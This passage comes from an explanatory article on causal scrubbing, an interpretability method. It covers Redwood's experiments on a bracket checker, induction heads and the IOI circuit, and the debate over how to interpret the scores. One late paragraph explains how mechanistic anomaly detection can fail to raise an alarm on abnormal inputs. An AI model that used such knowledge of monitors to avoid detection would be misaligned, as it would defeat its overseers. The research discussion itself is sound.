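The team acknowledged, however, that they could not have known from the 88% score that the claim needed correcting. Random strings that pass the count test usually resemble each other in other ways too, so a hypothesis that names a feature closely correlated with the real one scores only slightly lower.

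### More specific claims, lower scores

Having tested what the three heads report, the team began to specify how the heads obtain it. The table gives the main steps.

| Hypothesis about the bracket checker | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| Three heads report the count and horizon tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
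| The same, with a check on the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the count from head 0.0 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Head 0.0 writes the proportion in one direction | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Head 2.1 reads the horizon test position by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with an adjusted proportion | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both detailed accounts together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

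For the count test, the new claim was that heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely only on head 0.0's output and the embedding at the first bracket's position. Head 0.0's output carries the overall proportion, and the embedding shows whether the bracket is an opening one. The score fell from 93% to 88%. The team then tested whether head 0.0 mattered to these routes by replacing its output with that from a random string, and the score fell only to 84%. They considered the four-point difference significant, but it is small given that the test removed the supposed source of the count.

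They next wrote head 0.0's output as the sum of a value predicted from the proportion alone and an error term that the algorithm could swap freely. The score stayed at 88%, which supports the claim about how the head encodes the proportion. It isn't further evidence that the head computes the proportion, because if that claim were wrong, the score would already have dropped in the previous experiment.

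The account of head 2.1 did worse. If the head depends only on whether the horizon test passes at each position, the algorithm can draw the input for every position from a different string. The head then receives up to 40 independent draws and responds to a failure at any one of them. If only 2% of the substitutes that pass the test still carried some sign of imbalance, a string of 40 brackets would include at least one of them in about 55% of runs. The scrubbed model did call balanced strings unbalanced far too often. Its loss on balanced strings was 3.61, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss of 0.97.

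Looking for the stray signs led the team to a better description of head 0.0. It attends mostly to brackets from its own position onwards, but it also gives a little attention to those before. They replaced $p_i$ with an adjusted proportion,

$$p_{\text{adj}} = b\,p_{\text{before}} + (1-b)\,p_{\text{after}}$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the proportions of opening brackets before the position and from it onwards, and $b$ is the share of attention that goes to the earlier brackets. The adjusted test still classifies every string correctly. In a string with equal numbers of each bracket, the two proportions average to 0.5 when weighted by length. The head gives the later part more weight than its length would, so the adjusted value exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p_{\text{after}}$ does. Strings with unequal numbers fail the count test anyway. With this change the score rose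 from 77% to 84%, and the whole improvement came from balanced strings.

The team made another correction after swapping the input at one position at a time and looking for patterns among the strings that gave a high loss. They found, unexpectedly, that the position after the last bracket carried information about that bracket. Allowing for this lowered the loss by about two standard errors.

One increase in the score was spurious. The input to head 2.1 at each position is a sum of contributions from earlier layers, and the team drew these contributions from separate strings. This tested a more specific claim than the unadjusted position-by-position one and should have scored no better, but the score rose from 77% to 84%. The separate draws had diluted the stray signs, so fewer were strong enough to change the answer. The researchers rejected the improvement and suggested letting an adversary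 require that the contributions come from the same string wherever the hypothesis allows it, which would bring the score back to 77%.

The complete hypothesis combined the detailed accounts of both tests and scored 72%. Its loss of 1.22 is almost exactly the sum of the losses from the two accounts, 0.53 and 0.68. The team suspected that part of the shortfall came from a route they had declared unimportant, and had early evidence that head 1.1 detects some horizon failures and passes that information to head 2.0. That would also explain why, in the attribution plot, head 2.0 flagged so many strings that it should have passed.

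### A constant guess scores 87%

A score of 72% suggests that the team had explained most of what the bracket checker does. One of the researchers added a comment under the results with a comparison that makes this hard to maintain. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, a program that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) \approx 0.573.$$

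The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, more than twice as high. The constant guess scores about 87% under the formula for loss recovered. That is higher than the complete hypothesis and every version of the position-by-position account of head 2.1, and within about a point of most of the others. Only the 93% hypothesis scores clearly higher.

Comparison with shuffled answers makes a cautious guess look good here, as in the earlier True-or-False example, and the bracket checker's confidence strengthens the effect. Shuffling makes about 39% of its answers wrong, and the average loss on those answers is about 11, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 1 in 60,000.

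The researcher nevertheless defended the explanation as "still quite meaningful". Scrubbing preserves the model's extreme confidence, so the penalty is huge when a swap leads to a wrong answer. The researcher expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's outputs to make them suitably less confident would give a much lower loss than the constant guess.

The published accuracies give this some support. The scrubbed model classified 82% of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would have been right for 74%. If the scrubbed model kept its answers but gave each a probability of 82%, its loss would be about 0.47, which is below 0.573. With the same explanation, it would then recover 89% of the loss, 17 points more than before. So the swaps left the model with information about the brackets, and much of the missing 28% comes from misplaced confidence.

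The argument did not satisfy Tao Lin, who had written the software for the experiments. He replied that nobody else could be expected to care about scores below those of a constant guess unless they were given very extensive justification. The authors conceded that they should have included the comparison in their table.

### The standard story of induction heads

The induction experiments used a language model with two layers, each with eight attention heads, and no MLPs. The researchers identified heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as the previous-token head from their attention patterns. Unlike the bracket checker, this model had learned from ordinary web text, so they had to isolate the cases where induction mattered.

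They did this by comparing, for each token in the vocabulary, two simple ways of predicting what follows it. One used only how often each pair of tokens occurs in general, and the other gave extra weight to whatever had followed the token earlier in the same text. They kept the tokens for which the second method was better by some margin, and measured the model's loss only on predictions made right after one of them. They did not check whether induction gave the right answer in individual cases, so the explanation had to cover when the model uses induction as well as how.

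On this data the model's loss was 0.160. When the induction heads ran on an unrelated text instead, the loss rose to 0.213. The team treated this 0.053 increase as the whole effect to explain, so a score of 0% means the induction heads contribute nothing useful.

This baseline differs from the one used for the bracket checker, although an appendix by Redwood Research describes shuffled answers as the baseline for both sets of results. Suppose that shuffling the right answers had given the language model a loss of 5. Measured against that baseline, the model would recover about 99% of its loss even with its induction heads running on the wrong text, so every hypothesis about those heads would look nearly perfect. A score of 86% on induction is therefore harder to achieve than 86% on brackets.

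The standard explanation of induction heads is the two-head circuit from the "Mrs Dursley" example. Suppose the model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley" and has just reached the second "urs". In this explanation, the induction head's query comes from the embedding of "urs", its key at the earlier "ley" comes from the previous-token head, and its value comes from the embedding of "ley".

The team tested each of these statements by swapping activations. For the query and the value, they kept the token's embedding and replaced everything from the first layer with activations from another text. For the key, they kept only the previous-token head, and within it only the content of the preceding token. They took the head's attention pattern from the other text, reasoning that a true previous-token head attends in the same way whatever it reads.

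Tested separately, the value claim recovered 90% of the difference, the key claim 79% and the query claim 51%. Tested together, they recovered 35%. In an earlier replication, Scherlis had found that an idealised attention rule left about a third of an induction head's effect unexplained, and that also restricting where the head's inputs come from left about two thirds unexplained.

### From 35% to 86%

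The researchers then relaxed the standard story step by step, and each step showed something that the two-head circuit leaves out.

| Hypothesis about the induction heads | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard story | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
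| Four first-layer heads run normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads simplified, the fourth restricted again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Special cases for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The figure rose to 62% when the researchers accounted for the many first-layer heads that attend partly to the current token. These heads transform the token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads have presumably learned to use the transformed version. The researchers therefore included every first-layer head, but they still took the attention patterns from another text. This let the induction heads use the first-layer heads' usual effects, but not their adjustments to a particular passage.

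The team then allowed queries and keys to depend on three consecutive tokens, which raised the score to 76%. Under this hypothesis, an induction head can respond more strongly when a longer stretch of text repeats, as when both "D" and "urs" match the earlier "Dursley". Of the sets of positions the team tried, three tokens each for queries and keys was the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect. This fits a later finding by Saanum (2025) that some induction heads in a larger language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also take into account the tokens before the repeated one.

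The rest came largely from heads that attend to copies of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, head 0.2 attends to every earlier "Democratic" in the text. All the copies have the same embedding, so the head produces almost the same output as if it had attended only to the current word. But the copies are in different places in every text, so using the attention pattern from another text makes the head attend to the wrong words. When the team let three such heads and the previous-token head run normally, the score rose to 91%.

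They were happy with 91%, but the hypothesis now included almost nothing about what those four heads do, so they made it more specific again. They wrote the output of each copy-finding head as the output it would have if it attended only to the current token, plus an error term, and claimed that the error did not matter to the query. They also restored the earlier restrictions on the previous-token head. The result was 86%, the figure in Redwood's main post.

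The introduction to the detailed write-up gives 89% instead. That figure comes from a further refinement in its appendix, which accounts for places where the previous-token head fails to attend to the previous token. It fails after "a" or "an", around quotation marks and apostrophes that the model splits into two tokens, and at "." and "to". The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical groups and swapped attention patterns only within each group. They admitted the rule was crude, since the head behaves differently in different atypical cases, but it recovered another three points.

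In all six rows of the table, the joint score is within two points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard story, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or 36%, and the measured joint score is 35%. Errors in the query, the key and the value therefore seem to compound, so a hypothesis that scores 90% on each would score only about 73% jointly. Tests of one component at a time, like most of those before 2022, would miss this.

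Even the best of these hypotheses made a weaker kind of claim than the ones about brackets. They specified which heads and tokens the induction heads depend on, but not what any of the signals mean. Formally, every node of the interpretation passed on its input unchanged. Inputs marked as important in the hypothesis had to come from the original text, and all other inputs came from a single other text. The write-up acknowledged that the final hypotheses were neither fully specific nor fully understandable to a person.

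The 35% is also weaker evidence of errors in the field than it might appear. The team described the experiment to some of the researchers who wrote *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and asked them to guess the result. Their guesses were roughly right, so they did not believe that the simple circuit was the whole mechanism.

A researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood argued in *Some common confusion about induction heads* that people often mix up two definitions of "induction head". One describes a mechanism in two-layer attention-only models, and the other, a behavioural definition, describes how a head attends on repeated sequences of random tokens. Redwood's experiment counts against the standard account of the mechanism in the type of model for which it was proposed, but not against the behavioural definition, since heads 1.5 and 1.6 did attend as induction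 heads should.

### The indirect object circuit

Buck Shlegeris, one of causal scrubbing's eight authors, later reviewed the work in a comment under Redwood Research's main post. He wrote that the induction results showed the heads "are not the simple circuit which many people claimed", and that the team then got "mediocre results" on IOI. He pointed to a comment on the IOI results by Variengien, who had co-written *Interpretability in the Wild* and tested its circuit while working at Redwood.

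The set-up resembled that of the induction experiments. Variengien ran the routes in the circuit on the original sentence and everything else on a sentence from the same template with different random names. The score was the share of the original model's logit difference that remained, where 0% means the model no longer gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one.

The more lenient hypothesis left all the MLPs running normally on every route, because the original paper did not try to explain them. Among the attention heads, only those in the circuit kept their real inputs, and only along the routes in the paper's diagram. The average logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the original.

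The stricter hypothesis required the heads inside the circuit to influence each other without any MLPs or other heads in between. It made some exceptions, such as letting the name-mover heads read the names through the first MLP, and it allowed all routes into the earliest heads of the circuit. This hypothesis recovered 22%.

Both figures varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points for the lenient hypothesis and 64 for the strict one. Variengien suspected that different names trigger different structures inside GPT-2 small. With 100 sentences, though, the standard error of each average is only about six points, so neither average is close to the 87% that Wang and colleagues had reported for the same circuit.

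Variengien gave two reasons for the gap. First, inserting activations from another sentence does more damage here than inserting an average. Second, the original test kept or removed whole heads, so the correct output of any head in the circuit reached every later head, including ones that the diagram does not connect to it. For instance, the name movers could still receive the induction heads' output directly. Causal scrubbing preserves the signal only along the routes in the diagram, so it tests the arrows as well as the list of heads.

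Variengien was unsure what the numbers meant, writing in the comment, "I don't really know." Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is among the best small sets of routes for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, but that many other routes also matter that nobody can describe briefly. The results made the explanation look worse than the 87% had suggested, but Variengien thought they were not low enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims.

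### How many hypotheses the method rejected

Causal scrubbing sets no passing score, so how many of these hypotheses it rejected depends on the threshold one chooses. In another comment under the main post, an author suggested that scores like 95% would have made it reasonable to call an explanation basically correct. By that standard, all 17 hypotheses that Redwood reported for the three cases failed. The highest score was 93%, for the second-simplest claim about the bracket checker.

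However, the 17 hypotheses are not independent tests, because nine are versions of one account of the bracket checker, six of one account of induction, and two concern a single circuit in GPT-2 small. Their scores also use three different scales, so averaging them would be meaningless. The scores are also easy to confuse. The same author recalled scores "like 20% and 50%" for the induction and bracket explanations, but the published scores range from 35% to 93%. The recalled figures are closer to the two IOI scores.

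Some of the three original explanations did worse than others. The standard story of induction heads clearly failed, scoring 35% on a demanding scale, and the refinements showed what it was missing. The IOI circuit lost between half and four fifths of its effect, more than in the original paper's test. The broad claims about the bracket checker held up fairly well, but the score of the detailed version is hard to interpret because of the constant guess.

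Some features of the method make high scores less trustworthy than low ones. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples in which a wrong hypothesis passes because the swaps improve the model's performance on some inputs and worsen it on others, leaving the average unchanged. Low scores can also mislead, as with head 2.1, where one stray signal among 40 draws was enough to reverse an answer.

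The choice of cases strengthens the negative result in one respect. Redwood deliberately picked tasks that a simple algorithm can solve, because these should be the easiest to explain, and the team had already studied two of the three models in detail. If explanations fall short under those conditions, there is little reason to expect better ones for the messier behaviour of large models. But three cases can't establish how often published explanations are wrong, and only one of the three explanations, the standard account of induction heads, came from outside Redwood.

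## What a score proves: the dispute of early 2023

Redwood's low scores count against an explanation only if a true explanation would have scored close to 100%. A high score would count in its favour only if a false explanation could not have scored as high. Within a few months of publication, researchers, including some who had developed the method, had doubts about both conditions.

### Whether the bar is too high

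Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had co-written *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, welcomed causal scrubbing in a comment under Redwood Research's main post. He particularly liked the idea that a hypothesis amounts to a statement about which inputs are interchangeable. But he worried that the method "sets the bar too high for something being a legit circuit". He also raised the opposite concern, wondering how often well-meaning people would get false positives.

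Buck Shlegeris rejected the complaint that the test was too strict in a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (March 2023). He thought almost all claims about a model's internal structure could be written as causal scrubbing hypotheses. Any claim that can be written this way implies that a particular set of swaps will not change the model's average output. The algorithm makes all of those swaps together, so it tests an especially aggressive prediction of the hypothesis. If the loss rises, the prediction was wrong, and Shlegeris did not see how the hypothesis could still be true.

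Causal scrubbing can show that a hypothesis is false but not that it is true, because a false hypothesis can make a true prediction. Shlegeris regretted that the team had presented the method as a test of hypotheses. He would rather have described it as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis, which researchers can then compare with what the model does.

His reasoning is sound for a hypothesis taken literally, but researchers rarely mean their explanations literally. Someone who describes an induction head as looking for the last place where the current token appeared usually means that this is the main thing the head does. A rise in loss shows that there are exceptions, which that person would already have granted. The size of the rise then matters, and Shlegeris himself still had questions about how bad a middling score was.

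Redwood's team had already noticed a related inconsistency in its method. The algorithm allows swaps only between inputs whose values match exactly, yet the team was willing to accept hypotheses that lost some of the model's performance.

A hypothesis can also fail because the swaps create situations that never arise in the data. Suppose head A tracks the sentiment of a text and head B its topic, and a later layer malfunctions if their outputs come from texts in different languages, which never happens with a real text. The algorithm picks A's replacement to match on sentiment and separately picks B's to match on topic, so it would often combine an English text with a French one. The loss would rise even though the hypothesis correctly described how the two heads matter on every real text. Whether the hypothesis is false depends on whether it was meant to describe the model's behaviour on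 the data or under every permitted swap.

This ambiguity was still unresolved in June 2023, when *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) examined the method alongside its closest alternatives. Adrià Garriga-Alonso was also one of causal scrubbing's eight authors. Erik Jenner, who wrote the discussion, said he was confused about what it means for a mechanism to be important for the output when the aim is only to explain behaviour on one dataset.

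One of causal scrubbing's authors had a more basic doubt about the method's results. In a comment under the main post a few months after publication, this author wrote that their biggest regret about the project was having thought they knew how to interpret the scores. Tao Lin had pressed this point. When the first experiments came in, in November 2022, the author concluded that the explanations were seriously incomplete. By the time of the comment, the author was agnostic, and thought it plausible both that the explanations were good enough for alignment work and that they were "so wrong as to be basically useless".

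As a solution, the author proposed judging explanations by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or telling apart two mechanisms the model uses. Researchers would still search for explanations with high causal scrubbing scores, but they would judge the search by success at the practical task. The author compared this to language models, which developers train to predict web text but judge largely by whether they write plausible completions.

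### What the authors knew the test could miss

The main post also listed ways for a bad hypothesis to pass. Sometimes the dataset lacks the texts needed to expose the error. Suppose a hypothesis permits swaps only among texts with the same first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and the same last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. In an ordinary web dataset, each text probably matches only itself. The algorithm can then only replace an activation with itself, so the loss stays the same and the hypothesis passes without a real test. Researchers could avoid this if they could generate matching texts.

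Correlated features cause a similar problem. If the French sentences in a dataset are exactly the ones that mention Paris, then the hypotheses "this head detects French" and "this head detects Paris" sort the sentences into the same groups and get the same score. Redwood's team considered this a common way for an explanation to be partially correct, and thought the harm depended on how reliable the explanation had to be.

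A hypothesis may also score too high because it omits parts of the model that suppress a behaviour. In the indirect object circuit, inhibitory heads lower the logit of the correct name. Suppose that on a given sentence the name movers add 5.0 to the logit difference and the inhibitory heads subtract 1.5, which leaves 3.5. If the hypothesis omits the inhibitory heads, the algorithm runs them on sentences with other names, so they no longer lower the logit of "Mary". If the hypothesis also captures only 70% of what the name movers do, the scrubbed model's logit difference is again 3.5, and the hypothesis scores 100% despite both errors. Wang and colleagues had seen something similar when their cruder circuit, which lacked the inhibitory heads, came closer to the full model than their better one.

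The last case in the list comes from the variance of a sum:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X+Y) = \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)$$

Suppose two terms in a model's computation each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5, so their sum has a variance of 3. If a hypothesis lets the algorithm draw the two terms from different inputs, the covariance disappears and the variance falls to 2. When the variation is only interference between unrelated features, reducing it improves the model. The bracket checker's spurious rise to 84% happened this way.

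The authors thought the inhibitory heads and the lost covariance both showed that a hypothesis was not specific enough. They did not think these problems were unique to causal scrubbing.

### Wrong hypotheses that score 100%

An outside group wrote *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* with Redwood's code, teaching materials and computing resources. The group applied the algorithm to small hand-built programs instead of trained networks so that they knew the right explanation exactly and could check whether worse explanations got worse scores.

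Their first program adds four digits from left to right, as $((x_0 + x_1) + x_2) + x_3$. It could have added them in 24 orders, and the authors wrote a hypothesis for each. On the input 4, 9, 6, 1, the program's first partial sum is 13 and its total is 20. One false hypothesis is that the program starts by adding the first and third digits. Under this hypothesis, the algorithm may replace the 13 with the first partial sum from the input 7, 2, 3, 5, because 7 + 3 equals 4 + 6. That partial sum is 9, so the total drops to 16.

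The ranking was sensible. The true order had a mean squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. Exchanging the first two digits also gave 0, as it should, because the program computes the same partial sum either way. The other orders did worse, and the error grew with the number of steps that the hypothesis got wrong. But the case was favourable. The program never makes a mistake, so a swap that changed its answer could only raise the loss.

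A second program takes two digits from 1 to 9 and reports whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$. The hypothesis that it reports whether $x_0 > x_1$ had an error of 0, against 0.49 for random labels. This hypothesis predicts the program's output correctly but misdescribes how the program computes it. The algorithm does not detect the mistake because it checks each node only up to extensional equivalence, meaning that two procedures give the same output on every input. These two comparisons are equivalent only on the tested inputs. If negative numbers were allowed, 2 would be greater than −3, but 1/2 would not be less than −1/3.

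A one-node hypothesis that part of a model "sorts the list" therefore cannot distinguish quicksort from mergesort. As a commenter on the post pointed out, a hypothesis that breaks quicksort into its steps would fail on a model that uses mergesort, so more specific hypotheses can reduce the ambiguity. But some ambiguity will usually remain, and the post warned that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) later examined whether the field's criteria guarantee a unique explanation for a given behaviour. The reciprocal program already shows that causal scrubbing does not guarantee one.

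The failure is worse when the hypothesis is also wrong about the output. In one of the post's two examples, the inputs are pairs of bits, and the right answer is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when the bits differ. The model returns the first bit, but under the hypothesis it returns the second. The algorithm may therefore replace any input with another that has the same second bit, which makes the first bit random.

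| Input | Right answer | Model's output | Model's error | Average error after the swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The swaps raise the model's error on the two inputs it gets right and lower it by the same amount on the two it gets wrong, so the average error stays at 0.5 (the measured value was 0.51, because of sampling). The paper called this cancellation and described the hypothesis as recovering 100% of the loss. But the model does no better than random labels, which also give an error of 0.5, so Redwood's formula divides zero by zero and the score is undefined.

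Their other example has no such defect. The input is a list of digits followed by either +1 or −1, and the right answer is the sum of the whole list. The model returns the sum plus 2, so its error is always 2. Under the hypothesis the last number does not matter. On the input 3, 5, 2, +1, the right answer is 11 and the model returns 13. If the algorithm replaces +1 with −1, the model returns 11 and is right by accident. On 3, 5, 2, −1, the right answer is 9, and replacing −1 with +1 makes the model return 13, an error of 4. Each of these happens a quarter of the time, and in the remaining half the number stays the same:

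$$0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$$

Random labels gave an error of 6.0, so the wrong hypothesis recovers exactly 100%. The errors cancel only if the model makes mistakes. If it returned the correct sum, the same swaps would raise its error from 0 to 1. Cancellation also depends on the error measure. With squared errors, the average would rise from 4 to 6, so the errors would not fully cancel, but the hypothesis would still score about 96% on lists of three digits and a final ±1.

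The paper advised caution with models that do badly on the task, and made no claim about how often cancellation occurs in trained networks. Cancellation could hardly affect Redwood's bracket checker, because its loss was so close to zero that swaps had little left to improve. It could have a larger effect in Redwood's induction experiments, because the language model's loss was about three times the whole effect under study.

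### Four repairs and what they cost

The discussion under the post produced four ways to catch such errors. Applied to the two examples, they give these values:

| What the test measures | XOR, true hypothesis | XOR, wrong hypothesis | Sum plus 2, true hypothesis | Sum plus 2, wrong hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (the original method) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Average change in each example's error | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
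| Average distance from the model's own output | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Average error after an adversary refines the hypothesis | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 2 |
| Average error under the worst permitted swaps | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The simplest repair is to look at each example separately, which Redwood's researchers said they had begun to do. The experimenter averages the absolute change in loss on each example, instead of subtracting one average loss from another. This test can still miss a change in the model's answers. If a swap turned an answer that was 2 too high into one that was 2 too low, the size of the error would be the same and the test would record no change.

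Comparing the scrubbed model with the original model's own output closes that gap. For a language model, the natural measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities $P$ from one model and $Q$ from the other:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The KL divergence between the two models' outputs is zero only when their probabilities are identical. If the original model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, and the scrubbed model gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.37, whichever name is correct. The commenter who suggested this measure objected that causal scrubbing averages each model's loss against the labels before comparing the models, although two models can have the same average loss and very different outputs. Comparing the outputs first and averaging afterwards loses much less information.

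A reply in the thread defended the average loss with Redwood's earlier argument about noise. The reason given was that a researcher may want to know why a model does well on a test set in order to predict whether it will do well on other data. Random interference between features is irrelevant to that question, and so is a rule of thumb that the model occasionally uses without affecting its average performance.

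The commenter answered that a mechanism with no net effect on one dataset may have a large effect on another. A leftover circuit that memorised some training examples might add harmless noise to the model's outputs on the test set but ruin its answers on other data. And if researchers can write off every discrepancy as noise, they have a lot of freedom to defend false explanations. The two sides disagreed about whether errors that cancel on one dataset are likely to cancel on the next, and neither offered data. The answer probably differs from case to case, and an average loss doesn't show which case applies.

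Shlegeris proposed letting an adversary add any further claims to a hypothesis, after which the algorithm makes only the swaps compatible with both the hypothesis and the added claims. In the XOR case, the adversary could add that 01 and 11 are not interchangeable. The model then keeps its errors on those two inputs while the swaps still harm its performance on 00 and 10, and the average error rises to 0.75. The main post had already suggested such an adversary as a likely solution to the problem of hypotheses that leave out something important.

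An adversary cannot change the average error of 2 in the sum example, because within any group of lists that the adversary leaves interchangeable, the algorithm replaces +1 with −1 exactly as often as the reverse. As far as Shlegeris could tell, letting an adversary refine the hypothesis was the same as picking the set of permitted swaps that makes the hypothesis look worst. Another commenter replied that always inserting the single most damaging activation can be a harsher test than any such refinement. The sum example supports this, since always inserting +1 raises the average error to 3.

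Worst-case swaps catch both examples, but the scores no longer form a useful scale. The post predicted that a maximum would be less smooth than an average and would give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. One stray signal among 40 random draws had already disrupted head 2.1 in the bracket checker. If the algorithm searched for the most misleading string at every position, nearly any approximate account of that head would presumably fail completely. That would be a poor trade for people who were already unsure what a score of 72% meant.

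### Causal abstraction

The interchange interventions of Atticus Geiger's group at Stanford handle both examples correctly. The experimenter makes the same copy in the network and in the interpretation, and the score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of trials in which the two then give the same answer. In the XOR case, the network and the interpretation agree only on 00 and 11, so the accuracy is 50% even before any copying. In the sum case, they never agree.

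The Stanford group's network that adds three numbers shows the difference. Copying the partial sum was supposed to change the answer from 9 to 14. Causal scrubbing would not make this swap, because the two partial sums, 4 + 5 and 1 + 3, are different. It would insert a partial sum from an input such as 2, 2, 6, and the answer should remain 9.

| | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions |
|---|---|---|
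| What the experimenter alters | The network | The network and the interpretation |
| Which swaps | Only those that should leave the answer alone | Also those that should change the answer |
| What the result is compared with | The original model's average loss | The interpretation's answer on the same trial |
| Whether one component can have different values on different routes | Yes | No |
| Cost of a single run | Can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation | Grows in proportion to the size of the graphs |

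A reader of Redwood Research's main post asked whether causal scrubbing could also include swaps that should change the model's behaviour. The reply was that this might be a good idea, but the swaps might push the model so far from normal operation that even a correct hypothesis would fail.

Jenner and colleagues looked for hypotheses on which the methods disagree. One has a node for every node of the network, and each node just stores its input. Under this hypothesis, all information matters everywhere, so causal scrubbing can swap nothing and the score is 100%. The other methods reject it because it never computes the network's answer. Causal scrubbing can also reject a hypothesis that interchange interventions accept. Treeification lets it test combinations of activations that interchange interventions on the ordinary graph cannot produce, and a hypothesis might fail only on those combinations.

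Another example shows why the number of simultaneous swaps matters. A network has five identical nodes that each check whether the input is between 5 and 10, and it outputs the majority result. Under a wrong interpretation, two nodes check only that the input is at least 5, two check only that it is at most 10, one checks both, and the output is true when at least four nodes are true. If the experimenter copies a value into one node at a time, the network and the wrong interpretation always give the same output. The early Stanford papers copied one value at a time, so their tests would have accepted the wrong interpretation.

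Causal scrubbing rejects it if the dataset is varied enough. Suppose the dataset is 1, 7 and 18. The network's answer is true only for 7, so its average is 1/3. When the reference input is 7, the algorithm may run the "at least 5" nodes on 7 or 18 and the "at most 10" nodes on 1 or 7. Each of those four nodes is then true half the time, and the fifth is always true. The majority is therefore true in 11 cases out of 16, and the overall average falls from 1/3 to 11/48, or about 0.23.

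By January 2023 the Stanford group allowed several interventions at once. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023) also presented a range of existing methods, including circuit explanations, as special cases of causal abstraction. The final version, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), added causal scrubbing to the list. The tests share a theory but are not interchangeable, because each uses its own swaps and its own comparison, and those choices determine which explanations pass.

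### Permissive in theory, harsh in use

Jenner and colleagues compared a third approach, which Jenner had devised and called locally consistent abstractions. It checks one step of the computation at a time. In the toy model where D combines the verdicts of A and B, it needs translations, written $\tau$, from each activation to the value that the activation is supposed to represent. The condition for D is

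$$f_{D'}\big(\tau_A(a), \tau_B(b)\big) = \tau_D\big(f_D(a, b, c)\big)$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the activations of A, B and C, and $f_D$ and $f_{D'}$ are the computations that D and D′ perform. Translating the activations and then applying "or" should give the same result as letting the network compute D and translating that. Errors in one step do not carry over to the next. Jenner and colleagues gave the example of a simulated double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic. An interpretation that runs the same simulation with less precise numbers is nearly perfect by this step-by-step standard and, after enough time, completely wrong by the other two.

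A 2024 review of interpretability research ranked causal scrubbing as the most permissive of these three frameworks, which is hard to reconcile with Nanda's worry and Redwood's scores. The ranking makes sense if it compares what each framework requires for a perfect score. Causal scrubbing requires only that the average output stay the same under swaps that should have no effect if the hypothesis is true. Full causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, requires every variable in the interpretation to respond correctly to every intervention.

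Even so, the evidence does not fully support this ranking. Jenner and colleagues could establish only that an explanation that meets the full causal abstraction condition also passes both the interchange test and the step-by-step test. For every other pair of methods, they expected each method to accept some explanation that the other rejects. In the five-node example, causal scrubbing rejects an explanation that an early interchange test accepted.

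Researchers who use causal scrubbing write down specific explanations rather than the least demanding hypothesis that would pass, and the algorithm randomises everything an explanation omits. A less specific claim usually scores better, as happened in the induction experiments when the team let four heads run normally. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the hypothesis claims. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* calls for a measure of specificity for this reason but does not provide one.

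Jenner doubted that the strictest test was always the best. Strictness makes acceptable explanations harder to find, and he thought researchers understood its benefits very poorly. They hoped that explanations which passed a stricter test would hold up better on new kinds of input, but nobody knew to what extent this was true. Strictness could also do harm in some uses, such as mechanistic anomaly detection, where developers explain how a model reaches its answers on ordinary inputs and raise an alarm when the explanation stops fitting. If a strict test forces them to include a mechanism that operates only on abnormal inputs, the explanation will fit those inputs too, and the alarm will not sound.

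## Simpler descendants: path patching and automated circuit discovery, from 2023

In the induction experiments of December 2022, Redwood's researchers used only part of what causal scrubbing allows. Their hypotheses specified which heads and tokens mattered but not what the signals meant, and the researchers ran the rest of the model on one unrelated text. In April 2023, two papers developed this restricted form into separate methods. Path patching tests such a hypothesis with two inputs. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) starts from the whole network and searches for a hypothesis that passes the test.

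### Path patching

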